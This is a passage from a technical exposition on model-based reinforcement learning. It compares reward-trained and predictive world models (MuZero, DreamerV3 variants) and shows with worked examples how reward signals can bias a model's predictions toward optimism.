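A similar experiment on DreamerV3 blocked the gradients of reward and value prediction together on 14 varied tasks. Reconstruction again mattered most, but Hafner and colleagues found that the reward and value gradients further improved performance on some tasks. Isolating this kind of model from reward therefore reduces performance only slightly on average, but it can still do so on a particular task.

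DreamerV3 also outscored MuZero when both had 200 million frames, with a median of 830% of the human tester's score over 57 games, compared with 693% for MuZero. Results varied by game, and MuZero scored five times as much as DreamerV3 on Alien but less than half as much on Battle Zone. The two agents differ in too many other ways for these scores to show which training loss is better.

### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

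A value-equivalent model should predict value accurately, even if it gets details such as colour wrong. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model predicts value accurately. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent's networks at several points in training. Nothing in these environments is random or hidden, which suits MuZero's design.

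They started from a real state $s_t$, chose a sequence of $h$ actions, and measured the error

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

where $r$ is the reward that the actions really earn and $\hat r$ is the reward that the model predicts. The model encodes $s_t$ once and receives no further observations. The value network plays no part, so any error comes from the model.

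For actions the agent itself would take, the errors were close to zero over a few steps and grew with the length of the sequence. The sequences that He and colleagues tested were no longer than those the model is run for in training, which is ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout. MuZero's model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

They then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four in the other two. The pole task has two possible actions, so there were 256 sequences from each state. In all three environments, the model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. This pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too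 few for good and bad policies to earn different rewards. These errors are a problem for a planner, which is supposed to find policies better than the current one, because searching longer won't find a good plan that the model undervalues.

To measure the effect on planning, He and colleagues ran MuZero's tree search with the learned model and again with the environment's true rules. They replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the search depended on the model alone. They also ran the search with and without guidance from the policy network. Without guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout, and did much worse than search with the true rules in the pole task. With guidance, it beat the policy network alone in the spacecraft and pole tasks, though by much less than search with the true rules did.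 In Breakout, it didn't beat the policy network.

The policy network helps because of the way the search picks actions. At each latent state $z$ it follows the action $a$ with the highest

$$Q(z,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the action's estimated value so far, $\pi$ is the probability that the policy network gives it, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ is a weight that changes very slowly. After 100 tries of other actions, an untried action with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of $5c$, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets only $0.1c$. The search therefore spends most of its time on actions that the policy network already favours. Those are also the actions that the agent has taken most often, so the model has learned most about them. In the pole task, early in training, guided searches followed paths on which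 the model made smaller errors than it did in unguided ones.

Guiding the search with a policy network can hide a bad model. If the delivery robot had nearly always taken the ring road, its model could be badly wrong about the bridge, but the policy network would steer the search away from the bridge. The robot would perform well until the ring road closed and it had to plan a route over the bridge.

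The experiment provides limited evidence about training signals. Random play is a harsher test than MuZero's normal search, which relies on the value network at the end of each path. More importantly, the experiment did not include a predictive model, which might also fail on unfamiliar actions if trained on equally narrow experience. He et al. expect models trained with more informative losses, such as image reconstruction, to generalise better when data is scarce, but they leave this as a hypothesis.

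### Adding prediction to MuZero

EfficientZero offers some support for that hypothesis. It keeps MuZero's reward, value and policy losses and adds a self-supervised loss, which trains the model to make its predicted latent state match the encoding of the next observation. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) lists scores for both agents on 26 Atari games after two hours of play. MuZero's mean was 56% of the human score and EfficientZero's was 190%. The medians were 23% and 116%.

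EfficientZero's improvement over MuZero can't all be attributed to the extra loss, because the two agents differ in other ways. Hafner and colleagues point out that EfficientZero also resets levels early, which gives it more varied data and makes its scores hard to compare with those of other agents.

TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, uses a similar idea. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) reports that both agents use a design from image recognition in which a network predicts one encoding from another and a stop-gradient helps prevent collapse. In these agents, reward-accuracy gradients and prediction losses train the same latent state. This gives up gradient isolation, but the latent state no longer learns only from reward.

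### Taking the pixels out of Dreamer

MuDreamer arrives at the same mixture by starting from a predictive model, DreamerV3, and removing the image decoder's influence on the latent state. Burchi and Timofte instead train the latent state to predict value as well as reward, and add a network that predicts which action the agent took between two successive moments. The action loss doesn't depend on reward, but it makes the model represent whatever the agent can affect. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using the whole batch of training examples, prevents collapse.

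The two kinds of training work about equally well when nothing distracts the agent. On 20 simulated robot-control tasks with plain backgrounds, MuDreamer averaged 784.7 points per task, compared with 739.6 for the version of DreamerV3 available at the time. A later version of DreamerV3 averaged 786 across its 20 scores in the tables of Hafner and colleagues. (The mean and median labels are swapped there, so 786 is listed as the median.)

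Burchi and Timofte then replaced the backgrounds with videos of moving cars, using different videos for training and testing. MuDreamer averaged 517.0 and DreamerV3 only 83.6, not far above the 47.9 from random actions. In a task where the robot has to catch a ball in a cup, MuDreamer scored 904.5 and DreamerV3 27.9, slightly less than random actions. The decoders' images suggest that DreamerV3 did worse because its model reproduced details of the traffic and lost the robot's body, while MuDreamer's kept the body and blurred the background.

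This is the failure that advocates of value equivalence warn about. It requires a complicated, irrelevant background and a model that is too small, or whose loss is too badly balanced, to represent both the background and the robot. The two agents here had only 15 to 18 million parameters. DreamerV3 comes in sizes up to 400 million, and Burchi and Timofte did not test whether a larger model would have represented the robot as well as the background. MuDreamer, which has no decoder, still did badly on at least one task, in which an arm has to reach a small target. Its score fell from 733.0 with a plain background to 13.5 with the videos.

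Reward alone doesn't explain MuDreamer's success. The agent needed both a signal about value, from its value predictor, and a signal about the world, from its action predictor. On the plain backgrounds, its average fell from 784.7 to 628.8 without the value predictor, to 648.0 without the action predictor, and to 505.4 without either.

It did much worse in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which rewards are rare and an agent has to discover a series of achievements. Hauri and Zenke report a score of 7.3%, about half of DreamerV3's 14.5%, on a metric that gives more weight to discovering new achievements than to repeating familiar ones. They think the agent's actions carry too little information in this game to train the model well.

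Their own agent, Dreamer-CDP, replaces the decoder with a loss like a JEPA's. The encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, $u$, and a predictor uses the model's memory to predict the next one, $\hat u$. The loss is

$$-\cos\left(\mathrm{sg}(u_{t+1}),\,\hat u_{t+1}\right)$$

which is lowest when the two lists, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. As in Dreamer's dynamics loss, the stop-gradient is applied to the encoding. To help prevent collapse, the predictor also learns faster than the encoder.

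| Agent | What trains the latent state, besides its own dynamics | Control, plain background | Control, video background | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Images, rewards | 739.6 (later 786) | 83.6 | 14.5% |
| MuDreamer | Rewards, values, past actions | 784.7 | 517.0 | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP | Next encoding, rewards | not tested | not tested | 16.2% |

Dreamer-CDP's lead over DreamerV3 in Crafter could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward, 9.8 against 11.7. But it matched an agent with a decoder, which MuDreamer had failed to do.

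Hauri and Zenke also blocked signals one at a time. Removing the new prediction loss cut the Crafter score from 16.2% to 3.2%, while removing the reward head's gradient cut it to 12.7%. As with DreamerV2, prediction matters more than reward, but reward seems to matter more here than it did on Atari. This may be because reconstructing the whole image forces the latent state to keep nearly everything, including whatever predicts reward. A looser prediction loss lets the encoder discard information, and the reward gradient may then help determine what it keeps. The two experiments used different games and measures, so this is only a guess.

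All of these comparisons also omit changes in reward after training, when a predictive model should have its greatest advantage. Each agent trained in one environment and was scored on the rewards it had trained for. A fairer test of general knowledge would change the reward and measure how quickly each agent adapted.

### What competence at many tasks requires

Theory suggests that the range of tasks matters. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent that does well on a sufficiently broad set of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. The result builds on a 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues, which according to Nayebi assumes that the agent meets a standard of competence on every goal, never acts at random and can observe the whole state. Nayebi requires only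 good average performance and allows random actions.

The proof gives the agent a goal that includes a bet on the results of its own actions. For a given state, action and possible next state, let $p be the true probability that the action leads to that next state. The agent must try the action $n$ times, but first it must bet either that at most $k$ attempts will lead to the chosen next state or that more than $k$ will. It achieves the goal if it completes the attempts and wins the bet.

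Suppose that taking the bridge gets the delivery robot across 60% of the time. With ten attempts, the better bet is "more than $k$" when $k$ is anything from 0 to 5, and "at most $k$" from 6 upwards. An observer who saw only the bets could work backwards with the formula

$$\hat p=\frac1n\left(\sum_{k=0}^{n}(1-q_k)-\frac12\right)$$

where $q_k$ is the probability that the agent bets on "at most $k$". A robot that always bet correctly would choose "more than $k$" six times, so the estimate would be 5.5/10 = 0.55. With 100 attempts it would be 0.595.

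Real agents make mistakes, so Nayebi measures regret, the fraction of the best possible chance of success that the agent gives up. If the regret averages $\bar\delta$ over all states, actions, next states and values of $k$, then the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}+\bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}+O\!\left(\frac1n\right)$$

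for any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and ½ (here $\gamma$ measures how far a bet is from a coin flip, and is not the discount factor). The last term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With $\gamma=\tfrac14$, an average regret of 2% and 10,000 attempts, the first two terms add up to about 0.047. If the agent makes only one attempt, the bets reveal almost nothing. A robot that believes the bridge is down 51% of the time makes the same single bet as one that believes 99%, so it can succeed at such short goals with a very poor model.

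The theorem requires the environment to have finitely many states and actions, follow fixed rules, and let the agent get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the full state, and its actions must make some difference. The recovered model gives the probability of each result if the agent takes a given action, but it can't generally show what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

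Nayebi's conclusions are weaker when part of the state is hidden. An agent's bets on future observations may not reveal the exact probabilities, even if it bets perfectly at even odds. Researchers can recover them by also having the agent choose between betting on an observation and entering a lottery with known odds, because the odds at which it switches show how likely it thinks the observation is. The agent also needs memory. A half-raised bridge looks the same to a camera whether it is rising or falling, and a robot that doesn't remember which way it was moving will lose bets about whether it can cross in a minute.

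The most demanding assumption is the range of goals, because the agent has to do well, on average, at bets about every transition in the environment. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a robot that only delivers parcels along the ring road, however perfectly, or a champion Go program whose only goal is to win. It applies however the agent learned, so an agent could acquire the knowledge by predicting observations or by learning to earn reward on enough different tasks. This fits the earlier result that each additional policy or value function can only rule out value-equivalent models, until only the true one is left. With a wide enough range of tasks, the two approaches should converge on the same knowledge, and the practical question is which needs less data.

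### Accurate models that lose

Researchers usually check a world model by comparing its predictions with what really happens, but two papers from 2026 argue that this is a poor guide to whether the model is useful for making decisions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that researchers who build video models have run into objective mismatch again without using the tools developed to deal with it. They accept judging a video generator by its videos, but object when papers present a model as a basis for robot planning and support that claim with measures of how realistic its output looks.

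Yu and colleagues draw a distinction that is especially relevant to planning: a model can learn what usually follows an action in its data without learning what the action causes. Suppose the robot learns from recordings of human couriers who took the bridge only when they could see that it was down, so taking the bridge always works in the recordings. A model that doesn't represent the bridge's position could predict those recordings perfectly and still send the robot to a raised bridge. Yu and colleagues would test what happens when the agent chooses actions that the people recorded in the data would not have chosen, and whether the model ranks policies in the same order as the real environment does.

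Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows how an apparently perfect model can fail. A language model writes the rules of a game as a computer program, and a search algorithm uses the program to plan. Developers normally accept such a program if it predicts every move correctly in a sample of random games. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A version of the program without the rule could pass the check, and it was right about at least 98% of the states the planner visited. Over 4,800 games against an opponent that planned with the true rules, a planner using this version scored 0.404 (counting a draw as half a win), compared with 0.495 when both sides planned with the true rules.

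The danger of accepting such a program depends on the size of the check:

$$\text{danger}=\text{cost in play}\times(1-\text{rarity})^N$$

Here $N$ is the number of random games in the check, and rarity is the chance that each one triggers the missing rule. The loss in play from the missing rule was 0.091. The expected loss is about 0.07 with ten random games and below 0.01 with 100. Aguilar Martín found no such gap in small games whose rules were fully specified.

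The example shows that a model can be accurate on average and still make an error that decides who wins. The missing rule is itself a prediction error, so the example doesn't show that prediction is the wrong goal. A value-aware loss should give that error far more weight, but neither kind of training can learn a rule that never appears in the training data. The experiment also concerns programs written by a language model rather than neural world models, which learn their dynamics from examples. The language model translated the rules it was given and failed to infer the missing one even from examples that displayed it.

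A second game, Beacon, has hidden information, so the program must also work out which states are consistent with what a player has seen. Aguilar Martín built a faulty version by hand that made no errors in 8,156 checks on random games but lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed four errors, enough to reject the program.

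## Whether reward can pull a model toward what the agent wants

A world model can be wrong because its training data left something out, as happened with the board game's tiebreak rule, or because its training favoured errors that raise predicted reward. In the second case, the model's predictions would be biased toward outcomes that the agent is rewarded for. Whether this happens depends on which reward signal changes the model's parameters.

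### Three signals and a lottery ticket

Suppose a lottery ticket wins a prize of 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise wins nothing, so it is worth 2 on average. The agent's model has one parameter, $q$, its estimate of the chance of winning. A predictive model learns $q$ by maximising the expected log-likelihood,

$$0.2\ln q+0.8\ln(1-q),$$

whose gradient is $(0.2-q)/(q(1-q))$. Value matching instead compares the ticket's predicted value, $10q$, with its true average value of 2. For the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(10q-2)^2$, the update direction is $100(0.2-q)$. The return gradient is the slope of $10q$, which is 10 whatever the estimate.

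| Current estimate | Log-likelihood | Value matching | Return gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.1 | +10 | +10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −10 | +10 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −30 | +10 |

Log-likelihood and value matching both have their optimum when the estimate is 0.2, and both push it back toward that value from either side. Value matching penalises an overestimate exactly as much as an equally large underestimate, so overestimating has no advantage. The return gradient, however, keeps pushing the estimate upward, as it did with the drawbridge.

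Value-equivalent training, as Grimm and colleagues define it, uses reward to select what the model has to represent, but it doesn't favor errors that make outcomes look better than they are. If the model also had to learn the size of the prize, for example, a 0.4 chance of winning 5 would match the ticket's value just as well as the true odds and prize.

A mixture of signals can do so. Suppose a designer adds the expected return to the log-likelihood with a weight of 0.05. The objective becomes

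$$0.2\ln q+0.8\ln(1-q)+0.05\times 10q.$$

It is highest where its gradient is zero:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{0.2}{q}-\frac{0.8}{1-q}+0.5&=0\\
0.2-q+0.5\,q(1-q)&=0\\
q^2+q-0.4&=0\\
q=\frac{-1+\sqrt{2.6}}{2}&\approx 0.31
\end{aligned}
$$

The agent now expects about 3.06 from a ticket worth 2. If tickets cost 2.50, it will buy them and lose 0.50 on each, on average, while an agent with an accurate estimate would not buy them. More data would not correct the estimate, because the calculation already uses the true chance of winning. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.05, the estimate would be 0.92.

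### Targets that the agent supplies itself

So far, value matching has had the correct target, but in practice the agent often has to estimate part of it, as MuZero does in Atari games. Suppose the draw takes place long after the agent buys the ticket, so the target is the agent's own estimate of the ticket's value. If that estimate is 3, value matching moves $q$ to 0.3, almost the same error as the mixed objective produced. Estimates can easily be too high, because a planner tends to pick plans that its model overrates.

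However, this error comes from a bad target, so a better target removes it. If the agent had estimated the ticket's value at 1, the same loss would have moved $q$ down to 0.1. As real draws correct the estimate, $q$ moves to 0.2, whereas under the mixed objective it would stay at 0.31.

Farahmand's iterative loss is less prone to this problem because it uses the same value function to evaluate the model's prediction and the observed outcome. If the agent overvalues the prize at 15, the loss compares the model's prediction, $15q$, with an outcome that the agent values at 15 in 20% of draws and at 0 in the rest. The best $q$ is still 0.2, so the model has the right odds. The agent will still overestimate the ticket's value at 3, but only because its value function is wrong.

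### A loss that prefers certainty

Even with a correct value function, a value-matching loss can favour the wrong model. Voelcker and colleagues, in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, trace this miscalibration to models that make random predictions. Ideally, the loss would use the average value over all the outcomes the model predicts. That average often takes too much computation, so the training program samples one outcome from the model and compares its value with the value of the real outcome.

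For the ticket, the two values differ by 10 whenever the model draws a win and the real ticket loses, or the reverse. The average squared difference is

$$100\left[0.2(1-q)+0.8q\right]=20+60q,$$

which is lowest at $q=0$. Training would teach the model that the ticket never wins.

In general, the one-sample loss is the squared difference between the model's average value and the real average value, plus the variances of the model's values and the real values. Training can't change the real variance, but it can reduce the model's variance by making the model more certain. This bias toward certainty doesn't depend on what the agent wants. If the ticket won 80% of the time, the loss would be lowest at $q=1$, and the model would be too optimistic instead of too pessimistic.

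The correction is to draw several outcomes from the model, estimate how much they vary, and subtract the part of the loss that this variation causes:

$$\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}V(\hat x_i)-V(x')\right)^2-\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}}{K}$$

Here $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_K$ are the model's samples, $x'$ is the actual next state, and $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the estimated variance of the samples' values. Averaging four samples moves the best $q$ from 0 to only 0.1 without the subtraction, but to 0.2 with it. The method works because the program can sample its own model as many times as needed, whereas it usually can't repeat the real transition.

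MuZero's loss has a second problem with random models, because it also trains the value function. Suppose the model already has the right odds. When it draws a winning ticket and the real ticket loses, training lowers the value of winning toward 0. When it draws a losing ticket and the real ticket wins, training raises the value of losing toward 10. If this were the only training, the value function would end up giving both outcomes a value of 2, and the agent would have no reason to prefer winning. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and training the value function separately with a standard method.

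The original MuZero avoids both problems because its dynamics function is deterministic, so its predictions have no variance to reduce. A random environment does no harm by itself. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, if states and values vary continuously, some deterministic model can predict an intermediate state whose value exactly equals the average value of the random next state. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a model.

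They tested the correction on 1,000 small, randomly generated environments with 50 states each. The corrected version of Farahmand's loss reliably predicted values best, except in nearly deterministic environments. On simulated robots, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly helped a humanoid learn to move but made less difference to a robot dog. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones for the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic, so designers have some reason to use stochastic models, which need the correction.

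### Optimism as a way to explore

Some designers deliberately train the model to predict higher returns. This method, reward-biased maximum likelihood, dates from a 1982 paper by P. R. Kumar and A. Becker. An agent that fits its model to past data and then does whatever looks best will stop collecting data about everything else. The method was meant to solve this problem, as Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*.

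Suppose the drawbridge were down on 80% of trips, so that the bridge was worth 7.2 and the ring road 6.56. If the delivery robot took the bridge four times and found it up twice, it would estimate the chance that it is down at 0.5, switch to the ring road and never discover its mistake. An overestimate would not last, because the robot would take the bridge and further trips would correct the estimate. The model's best predicted return can therefore settle below the best return available, but not above it.

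Kumar and Becker's remedy is a bias in the opposite direction. After $t$ steps, the agent chooses the model $\theta$ that maximises

$$\alpha(t)\max_\pi J(\theta,\pi)+\frac1t\sum_{\tau<t}\ln P_\theta(s_{\tau+1}\mid s_\tau,a_\tau)$$

where $J(\theta,\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ would earn if the model were true. The weight $\alpha(t)$ must shrink to zero, so that the data eventually determine the model's predictions for the actions that the agent keeps taking. But $t\alpha(t)$, the weight relative to the whole record, must grow without limit, so that the bonus can eventually outweigh a few unlucky trips. For the robot, once this total weight passes about 1.24, the best-scoring model puts the chance that the bridge is down at about 0.85, and the robot tries the bridge again.

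Mete, Singh and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, the reward an agent loses by learning this way instead of following the best policy grows only logarithmically with time. The proof assumes that the agent knows in advance which transitions are impossible. In the lottery example, the weight stayed at 0.05 instead of shrinking, so the error was permanent.

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, add a similar bias to DreamerV3. Their extra loss includes the term

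$$-\alpha\sum_{\ell}A_\ell\,\ln p_\phi(z_{\ell+1}\mid h_{\ell+1})$$

where $A_\ell$ is the amount by which an imagined return beats the critic's estimate, after rescaling, and $p_\phi$ is the probability that the dynamics predictor gives to the next latent code. It is the actor's loss with the probability of an outcome in place of the probability of an action. When an imagined event leads to a better return than the critic estimated, training makes the model more likely to predict that event. A further term discourages the model from becoming too certain.

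On 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, the optimistic agent averaged 152.68% of the human score, compared with 97.45% for ordinary DreamerV3. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 percentage points between them, and in Krull the optimistic agent's median score was lower than DreamerV3's (7,215 versus 8,955). The optimistic agent's mean score was higher on 14 games, lower on 11 and the same on one. The benefit is more convincing where rewards are rare and exploration matters most. In Private Eye, for example, the optimistic agent scored nearly twice as much as DreamerV3 after 40 million samples.

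The bias has to be small. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.0001 and found that 0.1 badly hurt performance. They also kept $\alpha$ constant, although the theory requires it to shrink over time, and they acknowledge that this may be too simple. Their agents can benefit from optimism because they then act in the real game, where new observations correct the model. Dreamer 4 learns only from recordings and can't correct its model this way, which may be why its designers took care to avoid optimistic predictions.

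### Inferring the world from success

Optimism can also appear in a model when nobody has asked for it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews an approach that turns planning into a question about probability: given that everything went well, what did the agent probably do? To make this precise, each step has a yes-or-no variable for whether it was a success, and the probability of success is the exponential of the reward. (Rewards can always be shifted to keep this below 1.) Learning that every step succeeded changes the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, a complete sequence of states and actions, to

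$$p(\tau\mid\text{success})\propto p(\tau)\exp\left(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right).$$

The formula raises the probability of rewarding actions, as a planner should. It also raises the probability of rewarding events that the agent doesn't control, because a trajectory includes both. For the lottery ticket, it multiplies the 0.2 chance of winning by $e^{10}$, and the inferred chance becomes 0.9998. With a prize of 1 instead of 10, the inferred chance would be 0.40.

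As an answer to the question, 0.9998 is correct. If we know that things went well in this sense, the ticket almost certainly won. The mistake would be to use that figure when deciding whether to buy a ticket. Levine shows how the mistake enters the calculation of an action's value, $Q$. With inferred dynamics, the calculation is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\ln\mathbb E\left[\exp V(s')\right],$$

in which one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones. The ticket would seem to be worth 8.39. An agent that planned in this way would take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward. In a deterministic environment the problem disappears, because each action has only one possible outcome.

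Levine explains that the inference treats the agent as if it could influence the dynamics as well as its own actions, at a cost for departing from the truth. The remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and let only the policy change. The calculation then becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb E\left[V(s')\right],$$

and the ticket is worth 2 again. The agent's actions still depend on reward, as they should, but its beliefs about what follows from them no longer do. Dreamer similarly holds its world model fixed while training its actor. In both cases the restriction prevents planning from adding optimism, but it can't correct errors that the model already contains.

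### An optimistic model with a corrected reward

A designer could also let the model become optimistic and correct the reward to compensate. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach to solve the objective mismatch problem, training the model and the policy on a single objective. Any change to either one that raises this objective also tightens or raises a guarantee about the policy's real return.

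Let $p(\tau)$ be the true probability of a trajectory under the policy, $q(\tau)$ the model's probability for it and $R(\tau)$ its return, which must be positive. The logarithm of the true expected return satisfies

$$\ln\sum_\tau p(\tau)R(\tau)=\ln\sum_\tau q(\tau)\frac{p(\tau)R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\;\ge\;\sum_\tau q(\tau)\left[\ln R(\tau)+\ln\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right].$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The right side is the objective. It reaches the left side when $p(\tau)R(\tau)/q(\tau)$ is the same for every trajectory, so the best model is

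$$q^*(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}p(\tau')R(\tau')}.$$

This rule weights each trajectory by its return. Suppose a good outcome has probability 0.1 and return 10, and a bad one has probability 0.9 and return 1. The products are 1 and 0.9, so the best model gives the good outcome a probability of 1/1.9, or about 0.53. Unlike the pure return gradient, this rule can't give probability to an impossible outcome, because a true probability of zero stays zero after weighting.

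An agent that used the ordinary reward in this model would expect a return of 5.74, about three times the true average of 1.9. The altered reward prevents this. Its second term, $\ln(p/q)$, is negative for any trajectory that the model makes more likely than it really is. For the good outcome, the altered return is $\ln 10+\ln(0.1/0.526)=0.64$. For the bad one it is $\ln 1+\ln(0.9/0.474)$, which is also 0.64, the logarithm of 1.9. The inequality holds for every model, however optimistic:

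| Model's chance of the good outcome | Expected return with the ordinary reward | Lower bound from the altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the truth) | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| 0.53 (the best model) | 5.74 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 9.10 | 1.37 |

The accurate model gives a weaker guarantee than the optimistic one because the objective averages the logarithm of the return, which gives too little weight to a small chance of a large return. The table compares models only by this guarantee. Estimating how likely the good outcome is would still require the accurate model in the first row.

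Eysenbach and colleagues prove the formula for the best model using a more complex version of the objective, for which they haven't found a practical algorithm. Their algorithm uses a simpler version that divides the altered reward among the steps. This version is still a lower bound on the true return, but it may stay below it. Because the agent doesn't know the true probabilities, it estimates $p/q$ from the odds given by a classifier trained to tell real transitions from the model's. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal.

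Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent in a 10-by-10 grid where random nudges moved it in every direction equally often. In the learned model, the nudges pointed toward the goal. The agent solved the task faster than Q-learning, a standard method, did with a perfect model of the grid. In another grid, they forced the model to make the same prediction for all nine squares in a block, which blurred the obstacles. The altered reward kept the agent away from the blurred areas. When the classifier's term was removed from the reward, the agent tried to go through a wall.

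Like the new method, VMBPO trains the model and policy together, but it exponentiates the return, as control-as-inference methods do. In a small test problem, one state gave slightly more reward than another, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. VMBPO went for the windy state and received less reward than the new method, which chose the calmer one. Exact calculations in the first grid showed that the new method's objective always stayed below the logarithm of the true return, while VMBPO's was too high.

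The robot experiments support the theory less strongly. The altered reward hurt performance in these experiments because it penalises the agent for going where the model is inaccurate, which is often where the agent has most to learn. Eysenbach and colleagues so trained the policy without it but kept the optimistic model, which means the lower bound no longer applies. This version roughly matched MBPO, a leading method with an ordinary predictive model, on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four tasks with a robotic hand. They think it did better with the hand because their training method made the model more accurate, so these results don't show that optimism helped.

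However, the optimism was visible in a task where a robot arm pushes a puck. The model predicted that the puck would move toward the arm before the arm had touched it. The simulator is deterministic, so in theory the best model would have been exact. But a network of limited size can't be exact, and the return gradient could bias its predictions because it was still uncertain.

### A model trained on real reward alone

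All of these optimistic models had some other signal to keep them close to the data. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman and colleagues, 2019) removed that signal and trained a model only on the reward the agent earned in the real environment. At each step, the agent saw the real observation with a certain probability, and otherwise saw what its model produced from the previous observation and action. The policy and the model were trained together with a form of REINFORCE, and no loss compared the model's output with the real observation.

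Training the model on real reward raises the real return, whereas the return gradient raises the predicted return. Real reward should therefore not pull the model toward what the agent would like to see. It penalises only errors that lead to bad decisions. If tickets cost 2.50, an estimate of 0.31 makes the agent buy them and lose money, so training on real reward would favour a lower estimate. It would not favour 0.2 over 0.1, however, because the agent keeps its money either way.

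In a task where a cart has to swing a pole up and balance it, the agent usually succeeded when it saw only a tenth of the real observations, and about half the time when it saw a twentieth. Freeman and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside some of the learned models and tried them in the real task. The best could swing the pole up but balance it only briefly. The models had learned the difficult swing but not the exact point of balance, and in one of them the pole came to rest at a slant. The original agent could still balance the pole because it occasionally observed the real one.

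These models sometimes trained better policies than an explicitly predictive model of the same size did, but the advantage disappeared when Freeman and colleagues made the predictive model ten times wider. This is further evidence that ignoring irrelevant detail helps most when the model is small. The method also depends on the agent needing its model, because an agent that saw the real observation often enough to manage without predictions never learned the dynamics.

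In a grid with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical model learned to predict how the view would change when the agent moved down or right, but not up or left, and this was enough for the agent to do well. The model was a convolutional network, which applies the same rule everywhere in the grid. Fully connected networks, which lack this built-in structure, learned transitions that Freeman and colleagues couldn't interpret at all, though the policies that used them did almost as well. A model trained on reward alone can therefore be useful to its agent without giving an overseer any way to see what the agent expects to happen.

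The method also worked in a car-racing game, where the agent could still drive with 70% of the frames hidden. Its model predicted small movements of the car relative to the road and often anticipated the next bend. After many steps without a real frame, the model once predicted a bend that wasn't there, and the next real frame corrected it. A separate network had already learned to compress the images by reconstructing them, so reward had not trained everything.

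## How reward can still shape beliefs when its gradient is blocked

A stop-gradient or a frozen model prevents the return gradient from changing an agent's predictions, but reward can still affect them in other ways. It influences which observations the model learns from, which of the model's errors the agent acts on, how people react to predictions they read, and which designs developers keep. In language models, designers often don't block the gradient, because the same parameters hold both the policy and the knowledge.

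### Learning only where reward leads

Even a purely predictive model learns only from what the agent observes, which depends on the agent's policy. When the drawbridge is down on 80% of trips, the bridge is the better route (an expected return of 7.2 against 6.56), but as in the earlier example, a few unlucky trips can make the delivery robot abandon it permanently. Suppose the robot tries the bridge three times, sets its estimate $q$ to the share of trips on which the bridge was down, and from then on takes the route with the higher predicted return. It keeps using the bridge only if $q$ is above 0.729, so it abandons the bridge if it finds it raised on even one of the three trips. The chance of that is $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%.

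If exactly one of the three was up, $q$ is 0.67 and stays there, because trips on the ring road give no information about the bridge. The prediction loss on those trips can fall to zero without correcting the error in $q$. The robot estimates that testing the bridge again would lower its expected return by 0.56, so it has no reason to do so.

Now suppose the company pays 8 instead of 10 for deliveries by the ring road, which lowers that route's value to 5.25. After the same three trips, a robot still expects 6 from the bridge, so it keeps using the bridge, and further trips will probably move its estimate toward 0.8. The two robots started with the same evidence and minimise the same loss, and neither receives any gradient from reward. They come to different beliefs about the bridge only because their rewards differ.

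"What Model Does MuZero Learn?" reports a similar pattern in MuZero, whose model made larger errors about actions the agent seldom took. But MuZero also trains its model on reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data the agent collects.

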